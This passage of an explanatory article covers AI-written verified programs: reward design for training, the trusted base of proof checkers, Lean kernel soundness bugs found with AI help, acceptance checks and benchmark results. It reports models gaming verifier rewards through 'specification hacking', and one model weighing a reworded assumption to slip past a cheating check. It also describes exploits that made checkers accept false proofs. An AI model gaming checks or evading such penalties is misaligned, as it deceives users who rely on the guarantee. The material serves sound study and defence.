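Other projects train the model itself on verified programs. Human-written examples are scarce, and DafnyBench, a standard collection of Dafny programs, has fewer than 800. A verifier makes it possible to generate more, because it can pick out the valid programs from many candidates. ATLAS, which Baksys and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates verified programs at scale for training. SAFE, a system for Verus that Tan describes, trains the model on verified outputs and also turns incorrect attempts into examples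 of how to debug a proof.

One verified program can supply several exercises. Ma and colleagues delete the invariants and other hints from a program to create a pure proof task, which they call annotation repair. To create a vericoding task, which they call code generation, they also delete the program's body. The deleted text serves as a reference answer.

Training on model answers can nevertheless make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, to imitate the original DafnyBench solutions, its success rate on code generation fell from 66.1% to 53.2%. They explain that a finished proof shows what a solution looks like, but not what to try when the current attempt fails. The training set had only 626 programs, and the model wrote each training answer in one turn, whereas the test allowed it many. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger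 synthetic collection could achieve.

### The checker's verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead. Both Tan and Ma and colleagues use a method that samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each a reward. The advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is simply 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, the model learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, a group of *K* attempts is mixed with probability

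1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

With eight attempts per group, this is about 99% when *p* is one half but only about 8% when *p* is 1%, so the model learns very little from the tasks where it most needs to improve.

Tan's first experiment gave a program a reward of 1 if it verified and a partial reward of 0.1 if it only compiled. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 618 Dafny tasks. The model's average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

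Much of this improvement came from the model exploiting faulty tasks, which Tan calls specification hacking. In one task, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model had learned to return 0. In another, the specification defined a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The model had changed nothing it was supposed to leave alone, and Dafny correctly accepted the programs because they met their specifications.

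Tan then had another AI model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark, and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful to their descriptions, not too revealing and not trivial. The same method's average reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. With the easy gains gone, few groups of attempts contained a success to learn from.

Another experiment allowed up to four attempts per task. A program that verified on attempt *t* earned 0.75^(t−1), so success on the first attempt was worth 1 and success on the fourth about 0.42. The share of tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous experiment, but the later run used a different, larger model, Qwen3-30B, so the comparison can't show how much the extra attempts contributed.

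### Credit for part of a proof

Ma and colleagues dealt with the shortage of successes by rewarding partial proofs. Before training, they count the obligations that each task involves, in categories such as postconditions, array bounds and termination. If category *c* has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, the share discharged is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of these shares. In code generation, postconditions have the greatest weight.

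The specification of `Largest` requires only two postconditions, so an attempt that proves one of them would get Ω = 0.5. The wrong program that starts from 0 would get this score if it had only the second invariant, because Dafny could then prove that no element exceeds *m*. The correct program without invariants would get 0, because Dafny could prove neither postcondition. Partial credit measures how much the model has proved, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the program is closer to being correct.

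The full reward adds 2 to Ω if the program verifies, and subtracts penalties if the model has cheated. The possible scores are, from best to worst:

- between 2 and 3 for a verified program with the specification intact
- between 0 and 1 for an honest partial proof
- between −1 and 0 for a program that verifies only because the model changed the specification
- −1.5 if the model never submits anything
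- −2 or less if the model tells the verifier to assume what it should have proved

Fixing the list of obligations in advance also prevents a model from earning credit for trivial invariants. If each proved invariant earned credit, a model could score points by writing the invariant `true`, which always holds. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also test whether the model's invariants imply those in the original proof, which the model never sees.

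One system adds a second model as a proof specialist, which is trained only to repair proof annotations and then stays fixed. Whenever the main agent submits a program, the specialist replaces the annotations with its own, and the better of the two versions counts. A bad suggestion therefore doesn't worsen the agent's result, while a good one can complete the proof of a program that was already correct.

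The results on DafnyBench programs outside the training set, all with Qwen3.6-35B, were as follows:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of the original solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward for each obligation | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The two reward schemes used the same environment, number of training steps and settings, and each had a specialist, so the difference in code generation, 28 of 124 programs, is good evidence for partial credit. Ma and colleagues report the best version of each model as measured on these same test programs. This inflates all the trained models' scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. The specialist accounts for a small part of the gain, since the model trained on partial credit still reached 88.7% without it.

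Partial credit made almost no difference to annotation repair, which remained the model's weaker skill. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger general-purpose model without this training, solved 97.6% of the code generation tasks and 95.4% of the repair tasks. The trained model therefore came close to Opus at writing programs with their proofs, but not at proving programs it was given.

### What the reward teaches

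A model rewarded by the checker learns to produce files that the checker accepts, starting with the easier parts. In Tan's run with four attempts, about 70% of the outputs initially had the wrong format, falling to 1 or 2%. The share that compiled rose from roughly 5% to 67%. The share of individual attempts that verified increased much less, from 1 or 2% to about 10%.

The reward improved the model's first drafts, but the model did not learn to use error messages and gained very little skill at repair. Of 320 test episodes that Tan logged, 90 ended in a verified program, and in 87 of those the first attempt was correct. During training, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure ended with the model submitting almost nothing.

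Ma and colleagues obtained the opposite result. In DafnyBench code generation, their agent later succeeded in 38.2% of the episodes in which its first submission failed early in training, and in 53.7% late in training. On a benchmark based on changes to real Python projects, the figure rose from 27.6% to 89.3%. Several differences could explain the opposite results. Their agent had 20 turns and could see everything it had already tried, while Tan's model had four turns and saw only its latest failure. Their agent also received more reward for each additional obligation it proved, even if the proof was still incomplete. No experiment has separated these factors.

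Some of what the model learns carries over to other tools. Ma and colleagues tested their Dafny-trained model on Verus, which it had not been trained on, and its success rate on code generation rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The higher rate is still well below its results in Dafny, but the increase suggests that the model had learned more than Dafny's syntax.

The model can't learn from the reward what the specification leaves out. A model trained on the cowbell task learns that 0 is a good answer, no matter how reliable the checker is. The model also gets no reward for making a program fast or readable unless the specification requires it or another part of the reward measures it.

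Penalties for cheating work, at least against the kinds of cheating they cover. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the check for altered specifications and unproved assumptions, depending on the model's size. After training, the rate for the 35B model was nearly zero. But the check for unproved assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so a model might evade it by wording an assumption differently. Ma and colleagues describe a task whose specification no program could satisfy. The model recognised this, inserted an assumption to complete the proof, and was penalised. On its next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

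## The proof checker and everything else that must be trusted

In vericoding, the user has to trust the proof checker, but not the AI system that wrote the program and its proof. The user also relies on things the checker never examines, such as the compiler that turns the program into machine code and the processor that runs it. These are all part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved.

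### Finding a proof and checking one

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing later showed independently that no such procedure can exist. But a program can mechanically check a finished proof by confirming, one step at a time, that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. In the `Largest` example, the model needed three attempts to find two invariants, but confirming that they work took only six short pieces of reasoning.

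It therefore doesn't matter where a proof comes from. A language model may guess, copy or try thousands of variants, and the checker still rejects a faulty proof.

Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant should produce complete proofs that a separate, simple program can check. Anyone who distrusts the proof assistant can then write their own checker. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built the proof assistant Automath on this principle in 1967. Lean and Rocq follow the same design, with the kernel as the simple program.

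In a 2025 discussion archived by the Lean community, Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's kernel has about 20,000 lines of code and said that nobody had designed it to be as small as possible.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes another way that some proof assistants protect the core. In these systems, which descend from Robin Milner's LCF of the 1970s, a theorem is a special kind of value that only a few trusted functions can create, one for each rule of inference. A tactic can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. The system doesn't have to store the proof, so an outsider may have nothing to recheck later. Isabelle, which was used for the seL4 proof, is one of these systems.

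In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources and called it "proof-carrying code". One of their examples was the packet filter, a small program that runs inside an operating system and selects network packets for an application. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that the filter may read only the packet and its own scratch memory. The supplier sends machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The recipient uses the code it receives to compute the formula that must be true for the code to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the code on the way, the check fails unless the altered code also obeys the policy. Vericoding has the same structure, with an AI system as the supplier and a specification that can require correct results as well as safe memory access.

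### What users of Dafny and Verus trust

Dafny and Verus translate the program into verification conditions and use the solver Z3 to determine whether any values would make a condition false. For the second postcondition of `Largest`, Z3 looks for a sequence *s*, a result *m* and a position *k* that fit everything known at the end of the loop, but with *s*[*k*] greater than *m*. If Z3 finds such values, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that there are none, Dafny treats the condition as proved. The user must normally trust that result, because neither Dafny nor Verus produces a proof that a kernel could check.

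Z3 is much larger and more complex than a kernel, because its speed comes from many specialised procedures. *Agora* (2024), which criticises program verification for relying on so much trusted software, notes that even well-tested SMT solvers have many bugs. These include soundness bugs, which can make a tool accept a false claim.

The translator matters just as much. If it treated 64-bit integers as if they had no upper limit, Z3 could correctly prove that *x* + 1 is always greater than *x*, although adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number doesn't give a larger one on a real machine. The proof would be about a formula that doesn't match the program.

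Solvers have another weakness, which creates extra work but doesn't endanger the guarantee. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, later started Lean in 2013. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), Z3 had caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because a minor edit to the code could make the solver fail. A failed proof only delays a correct program and doesn't let an incorrect one through, as a soundness bug can.

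### False proofs that Lean's kernel accepted

A kernel can also have soundness bugs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several in Lean's kernel within about a month.

The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to how the kernel handled certain data types built from other data types. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary one. This step dropped any parameter that the original type mentioned but never used, so the kernel never checked what the file had supplied for that parameter. An ill-formed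 expression in that position was enough to prove the statement `False`, from which every other statement follows.

Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and these programs can send declarations straight to the kernel. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

Here are the main faults that Lean's release notes describe for those weeks. Nanoda is a separate checker for Lean proofs, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

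| Release with the fix | Fault | Who found or exploited it | Did nanoda have the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A harmful program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| 28 July | Unused parameters escaped checking | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | No, but an older version had another bug that the same proof exploited |
| 21 August | Earlier answers about equality changed later ones | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | No |
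| 21 August | A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam submitted an exploit generated by internal models | Yes |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Not stated | No |

The equality bug came from the way the kernel stored earlier results. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its procedure sometimes fails to recognise that they are. This is harmless on its own, because it only makes the kernel reject some valid proofs. For example, the kernel might find that A equals B and B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, however, it grouped expressions it had found equal. Checking A against B and B against C put A and C in the same group, so the result for A and C changed from unequal to equal. According to Lean, a crafted file used this inconsistency to derive `False`.

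Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents another checker for Lean, observes that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered an error possible.

A false proof can look convincing even if the kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem alongside the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for proved results. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings.

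People looking for bugs produced these exploits. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But models can clearly find such bugs when asked, and a model trained on the checker's verdict would receive the same reward for a false proof that passes as for a real one.

### Independent and verified checkers

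Because Lean can export a proof as data, a user can check it with several programs, and a false proof then has to get past all of them. This helps most when the programs have different faults. Although a week-old version of nanoda had a different fault from Lean's kernel, it also accepted the Collatz file. It checked the spot that the kernel missed, but wrongly accepted the expression hidden there because of a bug already fixed in the current version. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the code.

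Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against storing proofs for independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't work either. In his view, an LCF-style system gives the same protection without the burden of storing proofs. De Moura replied that getting past both checkers had taken two distinct bugs, so independent checking still works if users keep every checker up to date.

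Events in August supported de Moura's view, though not completely. Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the equality bug, the kind of case Paulson had not seen. But it accepted the exploit based on the faulty proposition test. A second checker helps, but both checkers implement the same complicated rules, and their authors can make the same mistake.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, lists 36 proof checkers, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. In late November 2026 it ran each one on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel judged all 247 correctly, and nanoda, another checker, rejected every invalid proof. Some of the less mature checkers still accept a few invalid proofs.

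Another remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Mario Carneiro began doing this with lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a proof for parts of the kernel, and work on the proof exposed one soundness bug. A newer checker, con-leche, has a full consistency proof. It shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

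This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on could also contain bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share the same bug. Lean has shipped with these checkers since version 4.35.0, and a single command runs them all. People used con-leche, among other programs, to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

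The assumption about set theory can't be removed entirely. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites the known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. For software, this assumption is probably the least worrying part of the trusted base, because an undiscovered bug in a checker or a compiler is far more likely than a contradiction in set theory.

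### The layers of the trusted base

De Moura said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that to trust a result proved in Lean, "you need to trust only the kernel". For a theorem in pure mathematics, the kernel is nearly all that must be trusted, provided that the formal statement is the intended one. A program also has to run, which adds further layers that must be trusted.

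| Layer | What the guarantee assumes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It demands what the user meant | A database may discard data because nobody required it to keep them |
| Axioms and hypotheses | Every unproved assumption is true in use | The assumption rules out the very inputs on which the program fails |
| Checker | It rejects every invalid proof | The kernel accepts the Collatz "disproof" |
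| Model of the programming language | Programs behave as the verification tool says they do | The tool treats 64-bit integers as unlimited |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means | An optimisation changes a result |
| Runtime and libraries | Supporting code for memory, files and so on is correct | A memory allocator reserves too little space |
| Operating system | It carries out the program's requests and keeps other programs out | A file read returns the wrong bytes |
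| Hardware | The processor follows its documentation | A memory cell changes its value |

The trusted components in the table vary by tool. In Lean, a program is already a definition in the logic, so a proof about it needs no separate model of the language. Proving things about Rust code in Lean requires a translator, which must also be trusted. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) adds Lean's elaborator, which translates human-readable Lean code into the kernel's internal language. A bug in the elaborator couldn't make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but it could lead the kernel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

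Gunton's article shows how a theorem's hypothesis can conceal an error. SP1 Hypercube executes programs for RISC-V processors and produces cryptographic evidence that it executed them correctly. In October 2025 its developers announced Lean proofs covering 62 RISC-V instructions. JALR, one of these instructions, adds a constant to the contents of a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 didn't set the lowest bit to 0, and a standard RISC-V test suite exposed the error.

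The theorem about JALR was nevertheless true, because it assumed that the sum is divisible by 4. The lowest bit of such a sum is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and the faulty design agrees with the official one in every case the theorem covers. The source code included a comment that this assumption was still unproved. Compilers almost never produce the kind of jump that fails, so the practical damage may be small. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought that JALR was correct.

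For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of a program they proved and list what they trusted. Peer review and the researchers' reputations used to give readers some assurance that the theorem proved about a system was worthwhile. AI systems now produce far more proofs than anyone can review that way.

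### lean-zip: faults outside the proof

The compression library lean-zip is a good example of the limits of a proof, because someone tried hard to break the library. Its round-trip theorem for the zlib format, that decompression gives back the original data, covers every compression level and every input shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte in binary units).

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip for bugs. He removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that the testing agent, Claude, wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. Claude then fuzzed the code, running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it crash. Sixteen fuzzers ran it 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors such as buffer overflows in lean-zip's own code, but they found two faults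 outside the part that its proofs cover.

One bug was in the Lean runtime function that reserves memory for byte arrays. For an array of *n* bytes, it reserves 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum is a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after 2^64 − 1. If the stated length of a file's contents is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is therefore 23. The runtime reserves a tiny block of memory, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into it. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

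The other fault was in the lean-zip code that reads ZIP archive headers. No theorem covered this code. It used the size given in a header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program compares the listed size with the size of the file and handles such an archive without trouble.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because the header reader was outside its scope and the runtime is part of its trusted base. The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is encouraging, but the round-trip theorem can't fully explain it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a malformed file that no compressor produced. Claude, which hadn't seen the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. As Lorica notes, a library that preserves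 data perfectly can still be slow or insecure.

Runtime bugs are unusually serious in Lean because the official kernel also uses the runtime. The counter overflow in the August table was also a runtime bug, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory it could be used to prove `False`. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

### Zellic's proof about machine code

One way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove the theorem about the machine code it produces. The security company Zellic did this with a partner, V12, in a project that began in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the result as the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux process running an ordinary x86 program. (x86 is the instruction set of most PCs and servers.) The proof, written in Lean, follows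 the process from loading through memory allocation, input and output to its end.

The theorem is about the bytes that the processor executes, so a compiler bug would show up as a program that doesn't meet its specification. The theorem also covers glibc, the C standard library that the compiler had built into the program. Covering glibc was much of the work, because it runs a lot of code before the program proper begins. For example, it chooses a string comparison function optimised for the particular processor. The one used here had 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in musl, a simpler library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V. Earlier proofs by Anthropic and a company named Theorem concerned RISC-V programs that used musl.

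In place of the compiler, the trusted base now contains a model of the processor, which states in Lean what each x86 instruction does to memory and registers. It also contains a model of how Linux treats a process. If the model of an instruction is wrong, the proof can be valid and the program can still misbehave. The theorem makes further assumptions:

- The processor is the specific one in the developers' virtual machine.
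- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- The program runs in a single thread.

It also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may do in that case, such as what it may print. Every run that gets past start-up must end as specified.

Keles approves of this approach but considers what remains to be trusted "still huge". Leip argues for it on the grounds that the models need to be built only once. A single x86 model works for programs from every compiler and language, so each new proof benefits from the checking people have already done on that model, whereas a model of one programming language helps only with programs in that language.

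Another approach is to prove the compiler correct once, as the developers of CompCert did for C. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, this took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Proofs about source code then carry over to the machine code, though the correctness proof doesn't cover all of CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2011 study in which heavy testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but did find some in its unverified front end.

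### What acceptance has to require

The checker's approval is only one of the conditions for accepting an AI system's work. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the AI system was trying to do.

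**The AI system must not be able to change the specification or the definitions it uses.** For example, the specification for the binary addition task uses `str2int` to turn lists of digits into numbers. If the model could redefine `str2int` to return 0 for every list, the requirement would become 0 = 0 + 0, and a program that always returned the same valid list would pass. *Vero*, the benchmark of whole Lean repositories, prevents this by copying only the sections the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project before grading.

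**The proof must contain no placeholders.** Lean shows a blue check mark beside a theorem even if it relies on a lemma whose proof is missing, so a user has to inspect everything the theorem depends on.

**The proof must not add axioms.** Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a missing proof appears as the axiom `sorryAx`. Three standard axioms are harmless, and a grader can reject any others. This is safer than searching the code for forbidden words such as `assume`, because a model might evade the search. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on the result of running compiled code, so the compiler must be trusted too.

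**The proof must be about the program that runs.** Lean lets a programmer attach a faster implementation to a function. Theorems still refer to the original definition, but the compiled program runs the replacement, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree. An AI system could define `largest` as "some number that satisfies the postconditions", prove that such a number always exists, and attach a replacement that returns 0. The theorem would be true and its list of axioms would show nothing suspicious, but the compiled program would be wrong. Verus's `external_body` attribute carries a similar risk because it makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking the function's code.

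The tool comparator automates much of this for Lean. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI system's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can do little damage, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it has the kernel check the exported proof and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. It can also run nanoda, which is useful because the Collatz bug affected comparator too.

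People don't always run these checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The following month, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

The requirement that the executed program match the proved one is the hardest to check automatically, because there can be legitimate reasons to replace proved code with different code at execution. Lean's own libraries do this for speed. *Vero* screens the agents' code with fixed rules and a language model that looks for suspicious replacements. A language model's check is much weaker evidence than a proof, so the safer policy is to forbid replacements in AI-written code unless the AI system proves them equivalent to the original.

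## How often AI systems succeed on single functions

By late 2026, the best systems could solve nearly all the tasks in some benchmarks of single functions. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for proofs. In November, it reported that the service had solved all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of textbook algorithms, writing each program and its proof in Lean at an average cost of nine cents per task. When *AlgoVeri* introduced the benchmark in February, no model produced solutions that Lean accepted for more than 20 of the tasks, even with ten separate runs at each.

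Auto-verification has improved just as quickly. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust. Ten models received the specification and a correct program for each problem, and the best model proved only 14% of the programs correct on its first attempt, using Verus. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all the programs correct in Lean.

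The later systems in these pairs of figures also had many more chances to correct themselves, and the VeriContest results come from different verification tools. The best-known figures from the benchmark that gave vericoding its name should also be read with care, because they combine the results of nine models.

### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They took some from existing verification benchmarks and deleted the programs and proofs. A language model wrote others from ordinary programming exercises or from documentation for mathematical software such as the Python library NumPy.

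To get the same problems in several languages, the researchers had a language model translate specifications and revise each translation when the verification tool reported errors. A translation can pass the tool's checks and still be worthless, for instance if a demanding postcondition becomes `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. A language model therefore compared each translation with its original, and the researchers read a random sample. After further checks for formatting and quality, 10,868 tasks remained. The main comparison omits 4,006 of these, all in Lean, because their specifications were weaker.

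Nine models attempted the tasks in the generate-and-repair loop, usually with five attempts per task.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| At least one of the nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |

The headline rates, in the bottom row, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, which usually means within 45 attempts by models from several companies. Someone with access to only one model would have solved far fewer tasks. The difference between the rows also shows that the models tended to fail on different tasks. On the Dafny versions of the HumanEval programming problems, for example, no single model solved more than 73%, but the models together solved 93%.

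Bursuc and colleagues published the benchmark in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The rates above come from the September 2025 version.

### Why success depended on the language

In Dafny and Verus, the SMT solver fills in many steps that a model would have to write down in Lean. Verus is still harder than Dafny because it verifies Rust code, in which integers have a fixed size. For example, to find the midpoint between positions `lo` and `hi` in a binary search, a model can write `(lo + hi) / 2` in Dafny, because Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. In Rust the sum might be too large for its type, so the model must prove that this can't happen or write `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, as one of the reference solutions in VeriContest does.

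Verus also lets specifications use "ghost" integers, which have no size limit, while the program itself must use Rust's own types, such as `i32`. Xie and colleagues found that models often copy the ghost types `int` and `nat` from the specification into the program, which then fails to compile even if its algorithm is right. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models have had fewer examples to learn from.

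Bursuc and colleagues attributed the low rate in Lean mainly to training data drawn from mathematics. Poor translation can't be the main reason, because models also did badly on tasks that people originally wrote for Lean. The best single model solved 15% of the 189 Verina tasks in Lean, but 76% of the 157 that the researchers translated into Dafny.

Translation may have had a larger effect on the Verus results. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 63% of the 172 tasks originally written for Verus, compared with 25% of all the Verus tasks. But these 172 tasks were also the easiest group in Dafny, so translation probably explains only some of the difference.

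*AlgoVeri* criticises such comparisons because the same problem can have a full correctness specification in one language and only a simple safety condition in another. For its own 77 algorithms, experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages. A language model also judged whether each accepted program used the requested algorithm without bypassing the verifier. The first figure in each table cell is the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted a solution, and the second is the share on which the solution also passed the language model's check.

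| Model and repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |

Dafny is still well ahead, so easier specifications can't fully explain its lead. Verus and Lean are harder to rank because Gemini did better in Verus while GPT-5.3 Codex got more solutions accepted in Lean. Some of the shared definitions are awkward to work with in Lean, which may have made the Lean tasks harder than necessary.

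In Dafny, Gemini corrected most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds because the model had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist and often failed to apply real ones correctly.

*SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a later post on a forum for the programming language Ada, describes a test in a fourth language, SPARK, which is a version of Ada designed for verification. The test used 26 of the Dafny specifications, translated into SPARK. A small model with 30 billion parameters, running on one desktop computer, solved 25 of them. Twenty-six tasks are too few to rank SPARK against the other languages.

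### Solution length and descriptions in ordinary language

Bursuc and colleagues also looked for features that predict failure. The length of the specification was a poor predictor. A short specification can be very hard to meet, just as Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state but extremely hard to prove. A long one may consist mostly of helper definitions, for which the model has nothing to write. The length of the model's solution was a better predictor, but it is less useful in practice because it is known only after the model has written the solution.

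The median problem in VeriContest has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines. GPT-5.5 solved at least 95% of the problems at every level of difficulty when it wrote ordinary programs from descriptions, but it was much less successful at proving given programs correct. Its success rate on proofs fell from 17% on the easy problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website, to 7% on the hard ones. On problems from Codeforces, a competition website, the rate fell from 30% in the easiest group to 4% in the hardest.

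Adding ordinary-language descriptions to the Verina tasks did not help the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested. In Dafny, the share of tasks solved by at least one model was 87.3% without the descriptions and 86.6% with them. In Verus, it was 46.8% without them and 37.8% with them.

Xie and colleagues found that descriptions did help when a model had to write only the program. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed the tests for 77% of the problems when given only the formal specification, 84% when given the description as well, and 98% when given only the description. The two findings are compatible because a description helps the model work out what program to write, which was rarely the obstacle in vericoding, but gives little help with the proof. The 98% also reflects how much more practice models have had with descriptions than with specifications.

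### Benchmarks that include writing the specification

Verina and CLEVER, the two earlier Lean benchmarks that also require the model to write specifications, date from May 2025. According to Paper Notes' summary, *VERINA*, the reference specifications in *Verina* (2025) are deliberately unusable as code, so a model can't copy one into its program.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets 161 problems in two stages. The model first writes a specification that must match a hidden reference specification, then a program that provably satisfies it. When Bursuc and colleagues (2025) used these problems as vericoding tasks, with the specification supplied, GPT-5 solved 3.7% and all nine models together solved 8.1%.

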